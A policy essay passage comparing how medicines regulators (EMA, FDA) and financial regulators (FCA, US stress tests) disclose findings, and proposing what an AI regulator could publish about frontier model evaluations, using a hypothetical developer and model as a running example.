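EMA's *Clinical data publication* page lists the documents the agency publishes: the company's overview and summary of the evidence, the report on each study, and three appendices. The appendices contain the study plan, a blank copy of the form used to record each patient's data, and the statistical methods. Anyone with an EMA account can read the documents, subject to terms of use. EMA publishes them whatever the outcome, including for medicines that it turned down or that companies withdrew.

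EMA does not publish the full datasets of individual patients' results, but the reports it publishes describe some patients' cases. Companies must anonymise these cases and explain how they did so in a separate report, which EMA also publishes.

After a committee of experts assesses a medicine and gives its opinion, EMA aims to publish the reports within 120 days. The company has until 30 days after the opinion to propose redactions, and EMA's review then takes up to 84 days, according to *Clinical data publication* (Quigley, 2024). Outsiders can therefore check the evidence while the medicine is still new, though too late to influence the committee's opinion.

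Some trials are still running when EMA publishes. If doctors and patients do not yet know who is receiving the medicine and who a placebo, early results could reveal it and spoil the trial. EMA's *Summary of changes to the 'External guidance'* (2025) mentions new guidance on temporarily redacting these results.

### Justifying each redaction

EMA treats information as commercially confidential only if it is not public and disclosing it may undermine the company's legitimate economic interest. EMA's *External guidance on the implementation of the European Medicines Agency policy* tells companies to assume that most clinical information does not qualify. For each document it proposes to redact, a company must fill in a table explaining what is innovative about each passage, which current development programme the passage relates to and how disclosure would cause harm. EMA discourages companies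 from blacking out a whole page to protect one sentence.

EMA then accepts or rejects each proposal. Its five standard reasons for rejection would also suit a safety report on Halvorsen's model, Tern.

| EMA's reason for rejection | What it means | How it could apply to Tern |
|---|---|---|
| Already public | Anyone can find the information elsewhere | Halvorsen redacts a description of a filter that is on its own website |
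| Common knowledge | The passage describes widely known practice | Halvorsen redacts the fact that two people scored each answer |
| Public interest | Readers need the passage to understand the study, its reliability or the product's safety | Halvorsen redacts the 9% failure rate |
| Insufficient justification | The company has not shown how disclosure would harm it | Halvorsen writes only "competitively sensitive" |
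| Irrelevant justification | The explanation does not match the passage | Halvorsen cites a contract with a supplier to redact the length of the test |

EMA gives long lists of information that companies may not withhold because disclosing it is in the public interest. The lists include the outcomes a trial set out to measure, changes to the study plan, statistical methods, inspection results, and side effects.

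The guidance also quotes justifications that EMA considers inadequate. One is that readers could take the information out of context and get a misleading impression of the medicine's safety. Another is that the company spent a lot of time and money developing its methods. AI developers could make both arguments about a failed test.

If a company still disagrees, it can ask the General Court to stop publication. EMA's *Clinical Data Publication (CDP) Questions and Answers (Q&As)* (2025) explains that, while the case is pending, the agency publishes the reports with the disputed passages blacked out, and it replaces this version after the court has decided.

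The main weakness is that EMA does not publish its assessment of the redactions. Readers see blacked-out text labelled as commercial information, but not the company's justification or EMA's reason for accepting it. Under California's frontier AI law, companies must justify their redactions publicly, but no official has to check them. An AI regulator could require both public justification and official review.

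### How much turned out to be secret

In the first year, EMA published documents from 54 applications. Companies proposed 454 commercial redactions, counting each piece of information once per document, and EMA rejected 345 of them (76%). It found the justification insufficient for 216 of the rejected proposals, and 172 concerned information that was already public. Some were rejected for more than one reason.

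Most of the clinical details that EMA agreed to protect concerned laboratory methods or future development plans. It also accepted redactions of some supplier contracts and payments to volunteers. Commercial redactions appeared on 134 of about 1.3 million published pages, or roughly one page in 10,000.

That last figure makes the reports look slightly more open than they were. Trial reports contain huge numbers of routine pages that no company would want to redact, and one missing line can matter more than 1,000 pages of tables. The figure also leaves out redactions that protect patients' identities. EMA accepted at least one commercial redaction in 35% of the applications. But companies proposed no commercial redactions in 26 of the 54 applications, so many of them evidently found publication acceptable.

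The pattern held for Covid-19 vaccines and treatments, where the commercial stakes were high. *Policy 0070 relaunch* (Quigley, 2023) reports that companies proposed commercial redactions in only seven of 46 applications. EMA accepted some of the proposed redactions in three of those seven, affecting 21 pages.

These figures suggest that a regulator should not accept a company's first list of secrets without checking it. Half of the rejected redactions covered information that anyone could already look up. The failure rate for AI companies' claims may differ from the 76% found here.

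### The cost of checking, and the policy today

Checking redactions takes staff time. In the first year, 26% of applications failed EMA's initial check of the company's documents, often because of misnamed files. EMA also missed its original publication deadline because it lacked the resources to meet it. It offered companies help with their first submission, and those that accepted were twice as likely to pass the initial check.

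In December 2018 EMA suspended the policy while preparing to move from London to Amsterdam because of Brexit. It made an exception for Covid-19 products from 2020. It next resumed publication for medicines with new active substances that received an opinion in or after September 2023. In May 2025 it extended the policy to major new uses of existing medicines and to all new applications except those for generics and similar copies.

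The suspension left a gap of nearly five years. In 2023 EMA had no plan to ask companies for the missing reports. In 2024 it proposed publishing documents from the backlog only on request, which would save staff time, but outsiders would again have to know what to ask for. If an AI regulator's duty to publish were only an internal policy, its managers could suspend it in the same way when money or staff ran short. A duty in legislation would be harder to suspend.

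In a pilot scheme, EMA and Health Canada reduce their work by having one agency review a company's redactions and both publish the result. The British and American AI institutes already publish some assessments jointly, so they could try something similar.

### The two rulings of 2020

Two companies went to court to challenge EMA decisions to release documents on request, rather than under Policy 0070. PTC Therapeutics wanted to keep confidential a clinical study report on Translarna, a medicine for a rare muscle-wasting disease. According to the law firm Jacobacci, another pharmaceutical company had requested the report, so PTC's fear of competitors was plausible. MSD Animal Health wanted to keep confidential five toxicology reports on Bravecto, a flea and tick treatment for pets.

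In November 2015 EMA decided to release all six reports with some redactions. In PTC's case, these covered details such as batch numbers, dates that could identify patients, and discussions with the FDA about the study's design, as Van Bael & Bellis' *Court of Justice of European Union Confirms General Court's Judgments* (2020) describes.

Both companies argued that a general presumption of confidentiality should protect the reports in full. They lost in the General Court in 2018 and appealed to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court. In September 2019 Advocate General Gerard Hogan, who advises the court, sided with them. Sidley's *Transparency vs. Confidentiality of Commercially Sensitive Information* (2019) called his opinions "promising", reflecting the hopes of the drug companies that such law firms advise. *CJEU rejects presumption of confidentiality of documents* (Bore, 2020)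 notes that the opinions surprised many observers.

The court rejected his advice on 22 January 2020 and dismissed both appeals. It held that an EU institution may rely on a general presumption but does not have to. EMA could instead read each report and decide which parts needed protection, as it had done.

The court then explained what a company must do to keep a passage secret. According to the press release Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court confirms the right of access to documents* (2020), the company has to:

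- identify the passages whose release would harm it
- explain the nature, purpose and scope of the data in them
- show how disclosure would harm its commercial interests in a concrete and reasonably foreseeable way
- do all this before the agency decides.

A general warning that rivals might misuse the data is not enough to keep it confidential. PTC had not given EMA the necessary explanations in time, and the witness statements it produced later could not help, because a court judges the agency's decision on what the agency knew at the time. MSD had also not identified precisely which passages would cause harm if disclosed.

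The companies also relied on data exclusivity, a period in which makers of generics cannot use the original company's trial data to get their own products approved. They argued that releasing the reports during this period would seriously undermine EMA's decisions on future generics. The court replied that those would be separate decisions, and that EMA had already decided on Translarna and Bravecto when it received the requests. A company might have a stronger argument while the regulator is still deciding.

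The think tank cep's *Third-party Access to Documents of the EU Medicines Agency* (2020) criticises the PTC ruling for imposing a disproportionate "duty of disclosure" on companies. It says the court recognised the risk of misuse but did not respond to it properly. This criticism has some merit, since a company can rarely prove what a rival will do with a document. But the court asked the company to explain what was in the passage and why it would be useful, not to prove that a rival had a plan. The company is better placed than anyone else to give that explanation.

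The headline of Sidley's *Highest European Court Confirms No Presumption of Confidentiality Over Documents* (2020) could mislead a journalist who wants an AI company's documents. The court ruled that EMA did not have to presume confidentiality, but it did not forbid institutions to do so. The rulings are therefore much more useful to a regulator that wants to publish than to an outsider whose request it has refused.

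The same access law applies to the Commission. To stop the AI Office from releasing Tern's 9% failure rate, Halvorsen would have to explain, before the Office decided, what harm releasing that figure would cause. Claiming that the whole file was confidential would not be enough. Halvorsen could also cite Article 78 of the AI Act, but no court is known to have decided how that article fits with the medicines rulings.

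### American refusal letters

When the FDA decides it cannot approve a drug application in its current form, it sends the company a complete response letter. The letter lists the problems and usually includes suggested fixes, such as another trial or repairs at a factory. The company can reapply, so the refusal is not always final.

For decades, the public mostly learned about the FDA's refusals to approve drugs from the companies that made them. FDA regulations generally stop the agency from acknowledging an unapproved application unless the company has already made it public. A company could therefore announce a refusal in its own words, or say nothing.

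In a 2015 study in the *BMJ*, a British medical journal, Peter Lurie and colleagues measured what companies left out. They worked at the FDA, so they could read the secret letters. They sorted the FDA's criticisms in 61 letters, sent between August 2008 and June 2013, into categories such as safety and effectiveness, and checked whether the companies' press releases mentioned them.

Companies issued no press release for 11 of the 61 letters (18%), and for another 13 (21%) they issued one that contained none of the FDA's reasons. Across all 61 letters, the press releases covered only 93 of the FDA's 687 statements.

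A press release could reasonably include few of the FDA's statements, because it is short and many of the points may have been too technical for most readers. But companies also left out serious problems. The FDA asked for a new trial of safety or effectiveness in 32 letters, and companies mentioned the request in press releases for 19 of them. In seven letters, the FDA reported higher death rates among patients who took the drug, and only one company's press release mentioned this.

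On 10 July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 refusal letters about applications submitted between 2020 and 2024. The letters concerned drugs that the FDA later approved, once the companies had fixed the problems to its satisfaction, and some were already in its public approval files. This first batch therefore revealed less than its size suggested.

The second batch, published on 4 September, was more useful because it contained 89 previously unpublished letters, sent since 2024, about pending or withdrawn applications. The FDA also said it would publish new letters promptly after sending them. It redacts trade secrets, other confidential commercial information and personal details.

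Publishing refusal letters promptly makes it much harder for a company to control how a refusal is first reported. OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra, for example, left out the simulated supply chain attacks that its safety document described. A short letter from a regulator on the same day would have given journalists something to compare with the announcement.

A refusal letter is also much easier to read than a trial report because it explains what the regulator thinks went wrong, whereas readers of EMA's trial reports have to work through the company's evidence themselves. But outsiders cannot use the letter alone to check whether the regulator was right.

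### Where the comparison with AI holds

Drug companies, like AI developers, hold most of the evidence about products that could hurt many people. Drug companies keep supplying evidence to medicines regulators even when much of it becomes public, but they have little choice because they cannot sell a new medicine without approval. The AI Office can also compel developers to supply evidence, but Britain's AISI cannot.

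The comparison is weakest for technical secrets. Publishing a trial report does not end a drug's patents, so rivals still cannot sell a copy. Data exclusivity, which lasted eight years under the EU rules in force in 2020, gives further protection. If a regulator published Halvorsen's training method, however, a competitor could often start using it the next day. This is a strong reason to protect the method, but it does not apply to the failure rate.

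The main trials of a medicine end before it is approved, and the medicine then stays largely the same, whereas developers often update AI models. Halvorsen could also train its next model on the 400 requests to make it look safer than it is, but a drug company cannot do this with a published trial plan. The AI Act has no approval decision from which to count 120 days, so the AI Office would need another starting point, such as the end of an evaluation.

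The most important difference is the risk of misuse. A report on Tern's safeguards might help someone attack the public, whereas a trial report rarely would, though it could expose a patient's identity. EMA does not look for commercial secrets in a document if the company has proposed no commercial redactions. An AI regulator could adopt that rule for trade secrets, because the company would suffer most of the harm from its own mistake. But the regulator would have to check every page for dangerous details itself, even if Halvorsen had proposed no redactions.

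## Financial regulators: naming firms under investigation and publishing stress tests

Medicines regulators publish most of their material after they have assessed the product. Financial regulators have also argued over whether to name a firm earlier, while they are still investigating it. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) proposed in 2024 to name firms under investigation more often, but dropped the main part of the plan a year later. American bank regulators published stress test results for 19 named banks in 2009, during a financial crisis.

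### The "exceptional circumstances" test

The FCA's policy on announcing investigations dates from 2001. The FCA announces an investigation only in exceptional circumstances, and only if doing so would serve one of five purposes: maintaining public confidence, protecting consumers or investors, preventing widespread malpractice, helping the investigation, or keeping the market running smoothly. It must also consider the harm to whoever it is investigating. Under this policy, it announced one or two investigations a year. It usually could not confirm an investigation even when the firm had announced it.

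The FCA's *Greater transparency of our enforcement investigations* (2024) describes a case in which this policy worked badly. In 2018 the FCA opened investigations into firms that had advised members of the British Steel Pension Scheme to transfer their pensions. It found that 46% of those who transferred had received unsuitable advice. Steelworkers kept asking whether they could trust their advisers, but the FCA named none of the firms. No single case passed the test because investigations into bad financial advice were not exceptional, even though the scandal as a whole was. In 2022 the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee told the FCA to look into publishing lists of firms under investigation where it had strong grounds to suspect serious harm.

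On 27 February 2024 the FCA proposed to replace its test for announcing investigations with a broader public interest test. According to Mondaq's *Transparency in enforcement*, the new test listed six factors in favour of an announcement and three against, with no presumption either way. About two-thirds of current investigations might have met it. The FCA later said it expected to name only a few more regulated firms, but firms had little reason to believe this when so many cases could pass the test.

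### The objections

Critics argued that if the FCA named firms at the start of an investigation, it would damage many that it never went on to punish. Their main evidence was that about 65% of the FCA's enforcement cases had ended without action. The FCA's *Our Enforcement Guide and greater transparency of our enforcement investigations* (2025) reports that 104 of the 133 responses to the first consultation came from firms, trade bodies and professional advisers. Many respondents said that the public would treat an investigation as proof of guilt, and that a small firm could lose its customers before the investigation ended. Customers who left in a hurry could also harm themselves, for example by paying early exit charges.

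The lobby group TheCityUK argued that the FCA could deter misconduct by announcing the type of wrongdoing without naming anyone. The law firm BCLP's *Response to FCA CP24/2* argued that naming firms under investigation would conflict with the FCA's statutory duty of confidentiality and the legal limits on publicly censuring firms.

In February 2025 the House of Lords Financial Services Regulation Committee concluded that the FCA had not made a convincing case. It thought the test gave the FCA too much discretion and could make Britain an international outlier. Its chairman, Lord Forsyth, called the consultation "an abject failure", according to WiredGov's *Failings in FCA proposals to publish enforcement investigations highlighted by Committee report* (2025). He said 56% of cases were closed without action. The two figures may be based on different periods or ways of counting cases, but both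 are above half.

A case that ends without action does not prove that the firm behaved well, since a regulator may also drop it for lack of evidence or to concentrate on something more serious. The FCA was dropping many cases at the time, and cut its open enforcement operations from 220 in April 2023 to 147 in November 2024. It also pointed out that none of the investigations it had opened into regulated firms since April 2023 had closed without action. But the strongest cases may finish first, leaving weaker ones that could still close without action.

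Later figures support that caution. Linklaters' *FCA releases latest stats on enforcement* reports that the FCA closed 36 operations in 2025/26, 44% of them without further action. That is an improvement, but a firm named at the start of an investigation would still have had a substantial chance of facing no further action.

### How much harm does naming do?

The FCA answered the critics partly by citing share prices. In 2016, it announced investigations into five firms on the same day and later closed all five without action. The parent company of Countrywide Assured, one of the five, lost 5% of its market value that day. Of the other four share prices, three rose and one fell by less than 1%. In *Increased transparency in enforcement*, the consultancy Grant Thornton looked at 26 announcements by Britain's competition regulator, which already names companies under investigation, and found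 that share prices fell by an average of 0.8% within a day. It called its analysis preliminary and simplistic.

These figures suggest that naming a large listed company often does modest damage. They are weak evidence about the harm to a financial advice firm with six employees, which has no share price and could lose half its clients in a month. The FCA accepted that share prices were relevant to only a small minority of its investigations.

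Announcing an investigation without naming the firm can hurt other firms. The FCA investigated PwC over its work as auditor of London Capital & Finance, an investment company that collapsed. Another regulator had already announced investigations into PwC and two other auditors of the same company. The FCA noted that announcing an investigation into one unnamed auditor might have unfairly harmed the other two. Similarly, it said that an anonymous announcement about a company in the Coinbase group, which runs a large cryptocurrency exchange, could have led to speculation about smaller rivals.

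### The revisions and the retreat

In November 2024 the FCA made four changes to its proposal. It would always consider the impact on the firm, and treat a serious threat to market confidence as a reason not to publish. Firms would generally get at least ten business days to object to a draft announcement, instead of one, and two more days' notice if the FCA decided to publish. The FCA promised not to use the new test to volunteer the names of firms it was already investigating.

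To show how limited the effect would be, it applied the test to 15 investigations that were not yet public and that it did not expect to finish soon. It would have kept six secret, probably announced two without names and possibly named the firms in seven.

This did not satisfy the industry. On 11 March 2025 the FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told the Commons Treasury Committee that he was dropping the public interest test for regulated firms because there was no consensus. The FCA (2025) said that consumer and whistleblowing groups had generally supported greater transparency. But requiring consensus gave the firms that might be named something close to a veto. Of the 65 responses to the second consultation, 61 came from firms, their representative bodies and professional advisers. An AI regulator that consulted on a similar policy would probably hear mostly from AI companies too,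 and should judge their objections on merit rather than number.

### What the FCA still announces

The revised policy took effect on 3 June 2025. It keeps the old test as the main one and adds three situations in which the FCA may speak publicly about an investigation without meeting that test.

| Situation | Does the FCA name the firm? | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Any investigation, including into a regulated firm | Yes | Exceptional circumstances, and one of the five purposes |
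| Suspected unauthorised business, or a suspected crime linked to unregulated activity | Yes | An announcement would warn consumers or investors, or help the investigation |
| The firm, an affiliated company or a public body has already revealed the investigation | Yes | The FCA confirms only what they have made public |
| A general lesson for the industry | No | An announcement would educate people or encourage compliance |

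The second row makes sense because the FCA has few other ways to protect customers of an unauthorised firm. It can often restrict a regulated firm's business before opening an investigation, but it has no such power over a firm it doesn't supervise.

The third row matters because many investigations become public anyway. On 1 June 2025 the FCA had 40 open investigations into regulated, listed or publicly traded firms, and 22 were already public. The firms had revealed 14 of these, often because stock market rules require companies to disclose information that could move their share price. A leak to a newspaper does not count, so a journalist cannot force the FCA to confirm a case by reporting a rumour.

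The FCA publishes anonymised information about its current investigations in a bulletin called *Enforcement Watch*. It has also promised to report each year how many investigations it publicised and then closed without action. This is a good safeguard because outsiders can use the number to judge whether the FCA names firms too readily.

The old test has also proved less restrictive than the FCA suggested. The High Court upheld an FCA decision under that test to publicise an investigation, and the FCA named the firm, TCPA, in January 2026, according to Mondaq's *FCA Enforcement Watch and beyond*. The industry had argued all along that the test let the FCA name firms when it really needed to.

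### The American stress tests of 2009

A stress test produces a finding, unlike an investigation, which begins with a suspicion. The regulator imagines a severe recession, estimates how much a bank would lose, and checks whether it would have enough capital (the shareholders' money that absorbs losses) left. For example, a bank that has $10 billion of capital, would lose $7 billion and must keep $4 billion is $1 billion short.

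In early 2009 investors did not know which large American banks could survive the financial crisis. The Federal Reserve and other regulators tested the 19 largest, each with more than $100 billion in assets. They explained their method on 24 April and published each bank's results on 7 May. In the harsher of two scenarios, the banks would lose about $600 billion over two years. Ten banks needed to raise a total of about $75 billion, including $33.9 billion for Bank of America.

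The regulators published a remedy along with the results. Each of the ten banks had to raise the money by November, and the Treasury had promised to supply capital to any bank that could not get it from investors. A bad result therefore showed investors how much capital a bank needed, without implying that it was about to collapse.

In *The Information Value of the Stress Test and Bank Opacity*, Peristiani, Morgan and Savino (2010) studied investors' reactions by comparing each bank's share price movement around the main announcements with the movement expected from the market as a whole. Investors had largely worked out in advance which banks would fall short, but not by how much. Banks with larger shortfalls than investors had expected did worse when the results came out. Peristiani et al. concluded that the test gave the market valuable information and helped to calm the panic.

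The evidence comes from 19 banks in one crisis, and it cannot fully separate the effect of publication from the effect of the Treasury's promise. But the evidence suggests that publishing only a "pass" or "fail" would have given investors little new information.

Publishing results does not make a weak stress test reliable. European supervisors published results for 91 banks in July 2010, and only seven failed. Ireland's two largest banks passed, but within months the country needed an international bailout, largely because of its banks.

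### When publishing every result does harm

*Stress Tests and Information Disclosure* (Goldstein and Leitner, 2018) presents a mathematical model of what a regulator should reveal about individual banks. In the model, banks protect themselves against risk by selling assets, and the price depends on what buyers know. Full disclosure can leave weak banks unable to sell at a price that would save them. But if buyers know nothing and are pessimistic, even strong banks may be unable to sell at a good price.

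In a simplified example, ten banks each own a loan portfolio and need $100 million in cash to survive. They can get it only by selling the portfolio. A strong bank's portfolio is worth $120 million and a weak bank's is worth $80 million. Buyers know how many banks of each kind there are, but only the regulator knows which is which.

| What the regulator publishes | Normal times: six strong, four weak | Crisis: four strong, six weak |
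|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Buyers pay the average, $104 million, and all ten survive | Buyers pay the average, $96 million, and all ten fail |
| Every result | The six strong banks survive | The four strong banks survive |
| A "pass" for some banks only | Unnecessary | If four strong and four weak banks pass, buyers pay $100 million and eight survive |

In normal times, publishing every result causes four banks to fail that would have survived if nothing had been published. In a crisis, publishing nothing is the worst choice, and the best is to give strong banks and some weak ones the same "pass" without showing which are which. Buyers do not lose on average, because they know that some banks that pass are weak and pay accordingly.

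The result depends on the strong banks agreeing to sell for less than their portfolios are worth. If they know that value, they may refuse, and the regulator then has to include fewer weak banks in the group. The example also leaves out that a bank has less reason to become stronger later if it expects the regulator to hide its weakness.

### Publishing the results or publishing the test

The Federal Reserve has regularly published stress test results for named banks since 2012. It released the scenarios, including figures for unemployment and house prices, and described its models in general terms. But for years it did not release the full models, the equations that turn a scenario into a loss for each bank.

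If the Fed's model underestimated losses on a certain type of loan, a bank that knew this could buy more of those loans. Its stress test result would improve even though the bank had become riskier. In 2013 Ben Bernanke, then the Fed's chairman, also warned that banks might copy the Fed's model instead of developing their own, and so all share its mistakes.

If a regulator publishes its stress test in detail and then leaves it unchanged for years, companies can pass it much more easily without being safe. This happened with Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two giant American mortgage companies. Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015) found in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* that after publishing the test, the regulator failed to update the model's estimates as the mortgage market changed. Both companies were still passing in early 2008, and the government took control of them that September.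 Publication was not the only problem, because the test also assumed too mild a fall in house prices.

Banks have a serious argument against keeping the models secret. Since 2020 the stress test results have helped set how much capital each large bank must hold, so a secret model works much like a secret law. Without seeing the model, a bank cannot predict its requirement well enough to plan properly, or point out mistakes in the equations. In December 2024 the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group for large banks, and several other business groups sued the Fed over this lack of transparency.

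Leitner and Williams (2023) analyse the same conflict in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*. In their model, publishing the test lets banks game it, but keeping it secret can make them avoid useful investments for fear of failing. Making a secret test easier reduces that fear, although revealing part of the test can still be better.

The Fed has moved towards the banks' position. In October 2025 it proposed to publish its models in full and to seek public comment on the scenarios and on major model changes. Michael Barr, a Fed governor who had previously led its bank supervision, voted against the proposal and warned that it would weaken the test. In February 2026 the Fed decided to leave banks' stress test capital requirements unchanged until 2027 so that it could consider comments on the models before using the models to set new requirements.

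### What carries over to AI

The distinction between results and tests matters even more for AI. A bank has to buy or sell real assets to fit a published stress-test model, and this sometimes makes it safer. Halvorsen could easily train Tern on published test requests without fixing the underlying weakness. Publishing the 9% failure rate would not let it do this.

The banks' complaint about secret rules still deserves an answer, particularly if a bad result could lead to a fine or a ban. Halvorsen should know what kind of danger the regulator tests for, how it scores the answers and what result it considers acceptable, but does not need to see the requests in advance. The Fed has traditionally tested banks on their holdings at the end of December and released the scenarios in February, when it was too late to change those holdings. An AI regulator could similarly take a fixed copy of Tern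 before revealing anything specific about the test.

The argument for hiding weak banks is much harder to apply to AI models. Even a bank with sound loans can fail if its customers expect it to fail and all withdraw their money at once. Deposit insurance reduces this danger by guaranteeing ordinary savings up to a limit, but large depositors and lenders may still pull their money out. If customers leave Tern after a bad result, Halvorsen loses revenue, but the model does not become more dangerous. A vague "pass" also cannot help users of an unsafe model the way it helped the weak banks in the example, because the model they are using would still be unsafe.

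The 2009 stress tests are more useful as a precedent for publishing a bad result together with a remedy and a deadline, although a regulator should still withhold a result that would attract attackers until the problem is fixed. An AI regulator has no equivalent of the Treasury's money, so it would have to be sure that the remedy worked.

The FCA's easiest rule to adopt lets it confirm what a company or another public body has already revealed. The European Commission goes further and names online platforms when it opens proceedings against them.

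Anonymous announcements would work less well for AI, because there are few frontier developers. The FCA regulates about 42,000 firms, so it can describe an investigation without identifying the firm. If a regulator announced that it was investigating an unnamed frontier developer, customers would suspect all of them, and the careful developers would have good reason to ask the regulator to publish the name.

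## What an AI regulator could publish, item by item

The FCA's dispute with the City was mostly about whether to name firms under investigation. An AI regulator's file contains many other items, and whether to publish depends on the item. The date of a request reveals almost nothing, but a description of a safeguard's weak point could help someone build a weapon.

The table lists a suggested default for each item. "Reviewer" means an independent official who rules on claims of secrecy, and a company could still challenge a ruling in court. The time limits are suggestions, since no AI regulator appears to have tried the whole set.

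| Item | Who sees it | When | Reason for delay | Who settles disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request sent | Public: date and topic | Within a week | The regulator plans an unannounced visit | Reviewer |
| Company named | Public | At once if all the leading developers got the same request; otherwise after the company replies or when proceedings open, whichever is sooner | Unfair damage | Reviewer |
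| Evaluation begun | Legislators in confidence, then the public | Legislators at the start; the public at the end, or after six months if it is still running | Speculation about a result that does not exist yet | Regulator |
| Model version | Public | With the result | The company has not announced the model | Reviewer |
| Risk tested | Public: broad category | When the evaluation ends | A narrower description would point to an unfixed weakness | Regulator |
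| Headline result, with uncertainty | Public | After the company has replied and the regulator has decided what to do | Unfair damage; misuse, until the repair is finished | Reviewer |
| Test method | Public in outline; other testing institutes in full | With the result | Details of the scoring could help a company game the next test | Regulator |
| Test items | Other testing institutes; the public sees harmless ones | When the regulator retires them | Spoiling the test; misuse | Regulator |
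| Safeguard design | Named experts; the public gets a general description | Details only after every affected developer has fixed the weakness, if ever | Misuse; business secrets | Reviewer |
| Preliminary findings | The company in full; the public gets a summary | The same day | Time to remove secrets from the summary | Reviewer |
| Commitments | Public | When they become binding | Business secrets in technical passages | Reviewer |
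| Decision | Public | Summary the same day; redacted text within 60 days | Time to agree redactions | Reviewer |
| Closure without action | Public if the case was public; otherwise only in statistics | The same day | Naming a company that nobody had suspected | The company, which may choose to be named |

Halvorsen has to provide access to Tern, so it would know about an evaluation and could prepare for it even if the public didn't know. The delay only spares the company weeks of rumour. The six-month limit stops a regulator from hiding an awkward evaluation by never finishing it.

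### A public case register

A case register is a web page with one line for each case. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for security flaws in software, keeps something similar. In July 2025, Willis (2025) announced that the team would publish four facts within about a week of reporting a flaw: who received the report, which product the flaw affects, the date of the report, and when the 90-day deadline for full disclosure expires. An early line in Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* (2025) lists a report to Microsoft about Windows, dated 17 July 2025, with a deadline of 15 October. An attacker learns very little from this, because Windows is a huge product.

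An AI register could list the company, the model, the stage of the case, the date it reached that stage and the next deadline. The deadline may be the most useful, since it lets outsiders see when a case has stalled.

The register could also record refusals to give evaluators access to a model. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) reports that Anthropic did not give Britain's AISI access to its Mythos 5.1 model before release. A test that never happened produces no report, so readers of AISI's publications could easily miss its absence.

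A register would take little work because the regulator already tracks the dates. The main objection is that being listed could stigmatize a developer, which was also the main objection to the FCA's plan. The regulator can reduce the stigma by explaining each stage on the page, listing routine requests to all developers as a single entry, and displaying the closing of a case as prominently as its opening. Some harm would remain, particularly to young companies looking for investors.

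A register also covers only what the regulator treats as a case. If officials settled most problems informally, the register would stay nearly empty, and outsiders might conclude that nothing was wrong.

### Twenty models, twelve evaluations

Suppose there are 20 frontier models on the market. The regulator has evaluated 12 of them and found that three broke the rules.

| | Number of models | If the regulator publishes only breaches | If it keeps a register of completed evaluations |
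|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluated, breach found | 3 | The public sees a breach | The public sees a breach and a date |
| Evaluated, no breach found | 9 | The public sees nothing | The public sees "no breach found" and a date |
| Not evaluated | 8 | The public sees nothing | The model is not on the register |

If the regulator publishes only breaches, the public hears nothing about 17 of the 20 models. The regulator tested nine of those 17, so the chance that it tested any one of them is 53%. It tested 12 of all 20, or 60%, so a model's absence from the published breaches makes it slightly less likely that the regulator tested it. Readers could not work out the 53% unless the regulator published its totals.

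This matters to a hospital that wants to use one of the 17. Three of the 12 tested models (25%) broke the rules. If the eight untested models are no better or worse, about two of them would also fail. If the regulator publishes only breaches, the hospital estimates the same risk for all 17 models, about 2 in 17, or 12%. With a register, it can estimate a risk of 25% for the eight untested models and a much lower risk for the other nine.

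The nine models with no detected breach may still have broken the rules, because tests miss things. If the regulator's test catches four breaches in five and found three among the 12 models, the expected number of models that broke the rules is 3.75. Spreading the remaining 0.75 over the nine models gives each about an 8% chance of having an undetected breach. False reassurance is therefore a serious objection to a register. Each of the nine entries should say "no breach found" instead of "safe", name the risk tested and link to the method.

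Each entry contains the model's name, the risk tested, the date and the outcome. A rival could not use any of this to build a better model, so the register removes the doubt without revealing a business secret. The developers of the eight untested models might complain that readers will take their absence as a warning. The regulator could answer by publishing how it decides which models to test first. If it starts with the riskiest, the untested models are probably safer than readers would infer from the 25% figure.

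A similar doubt already exists about companies' own tests. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models from nine Chinese companies and found no safety disclosure for 813 of them. The companies could have tested some of those models privately.

### Reporting a result that readers can judge

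Readers learn little from a percentage score alone. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a checklist for reporting tests of whether a model could help with chemical or biological weapons. Under the checklist, developed with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies, a report would include the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, the number of runs, the uncertainty in the results, a comparison with human performance and the result that would have counted as dangerous.

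They wrote the checklist for benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions, but much of it would suit the test of Tern. A notice might read:

> Between 1 and 21 March, specialists sent 400 requests for help with biological weapons to the public version of Tern 2.1, with its safeguards on. Tern gave dangerous help in 36 cases (9%; 95% confidence interval 6% to 12%). Two people scored each answer. We had set a limit of 2% before the test. We are withholding the requests because they could help an attacker and we plan to reuse them.

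Even the lower end of the confidence interval is three times the limit, so chance is unlikely to explain the result. If the specialists had sent only 22 requests and two had succeeded, the failure rate would still have been 9%, but the interval would have run from about 1% to 29%, and the regulator could not have been confident that Tern was over the limit.

Where a detail is too sensitive to publish, McCaslin and colleagues suggest giving it to an independent third party, such as a government testing institute, and including that party's statement in the report. A regulator could ask another country's institute to fill this role. The checklist covers only the quality of the reporting, so a regulator could complete every item even if the test it ran was poor.

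Few published results come close to this standard. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. At least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported results. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold in about half of the cases. If Halvorsen's own figure for Tern differs from the regulator's, neither side is necessarily lying, and the settings would help readers see why the figures differ.

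A result also depends on judgement calls that look technical. Martino Lena gives an example from OpenAI's tests of what GPT-6 Astra could do. When Astra refused a dangerous request, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have helped. This is cautious, but another company could choose differently and report a lower score for the same behaviour. She proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the judgement calls developers have to make, and that developers explain what they decided on each one.

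Her list would make companies easier to compare, though they could still fill it with bland explanations. The regulator should also disclose its own choices. If it counted a half-useful answer from Tern as a failure, readers need to know that before they compare the 9% with anyone else's figure.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also proposes a standard public summary that states the audit's scope, conclusions and level of assurance, meaning how much confidence readers can place in the audit. Other auditors who can read the unredacted report should be able to repeat its key steps and reach similar conclusions. A regulator could adopt the same rule for its own tests, which would give it a reason to keep proper records.

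### Publishing the method but not the questions

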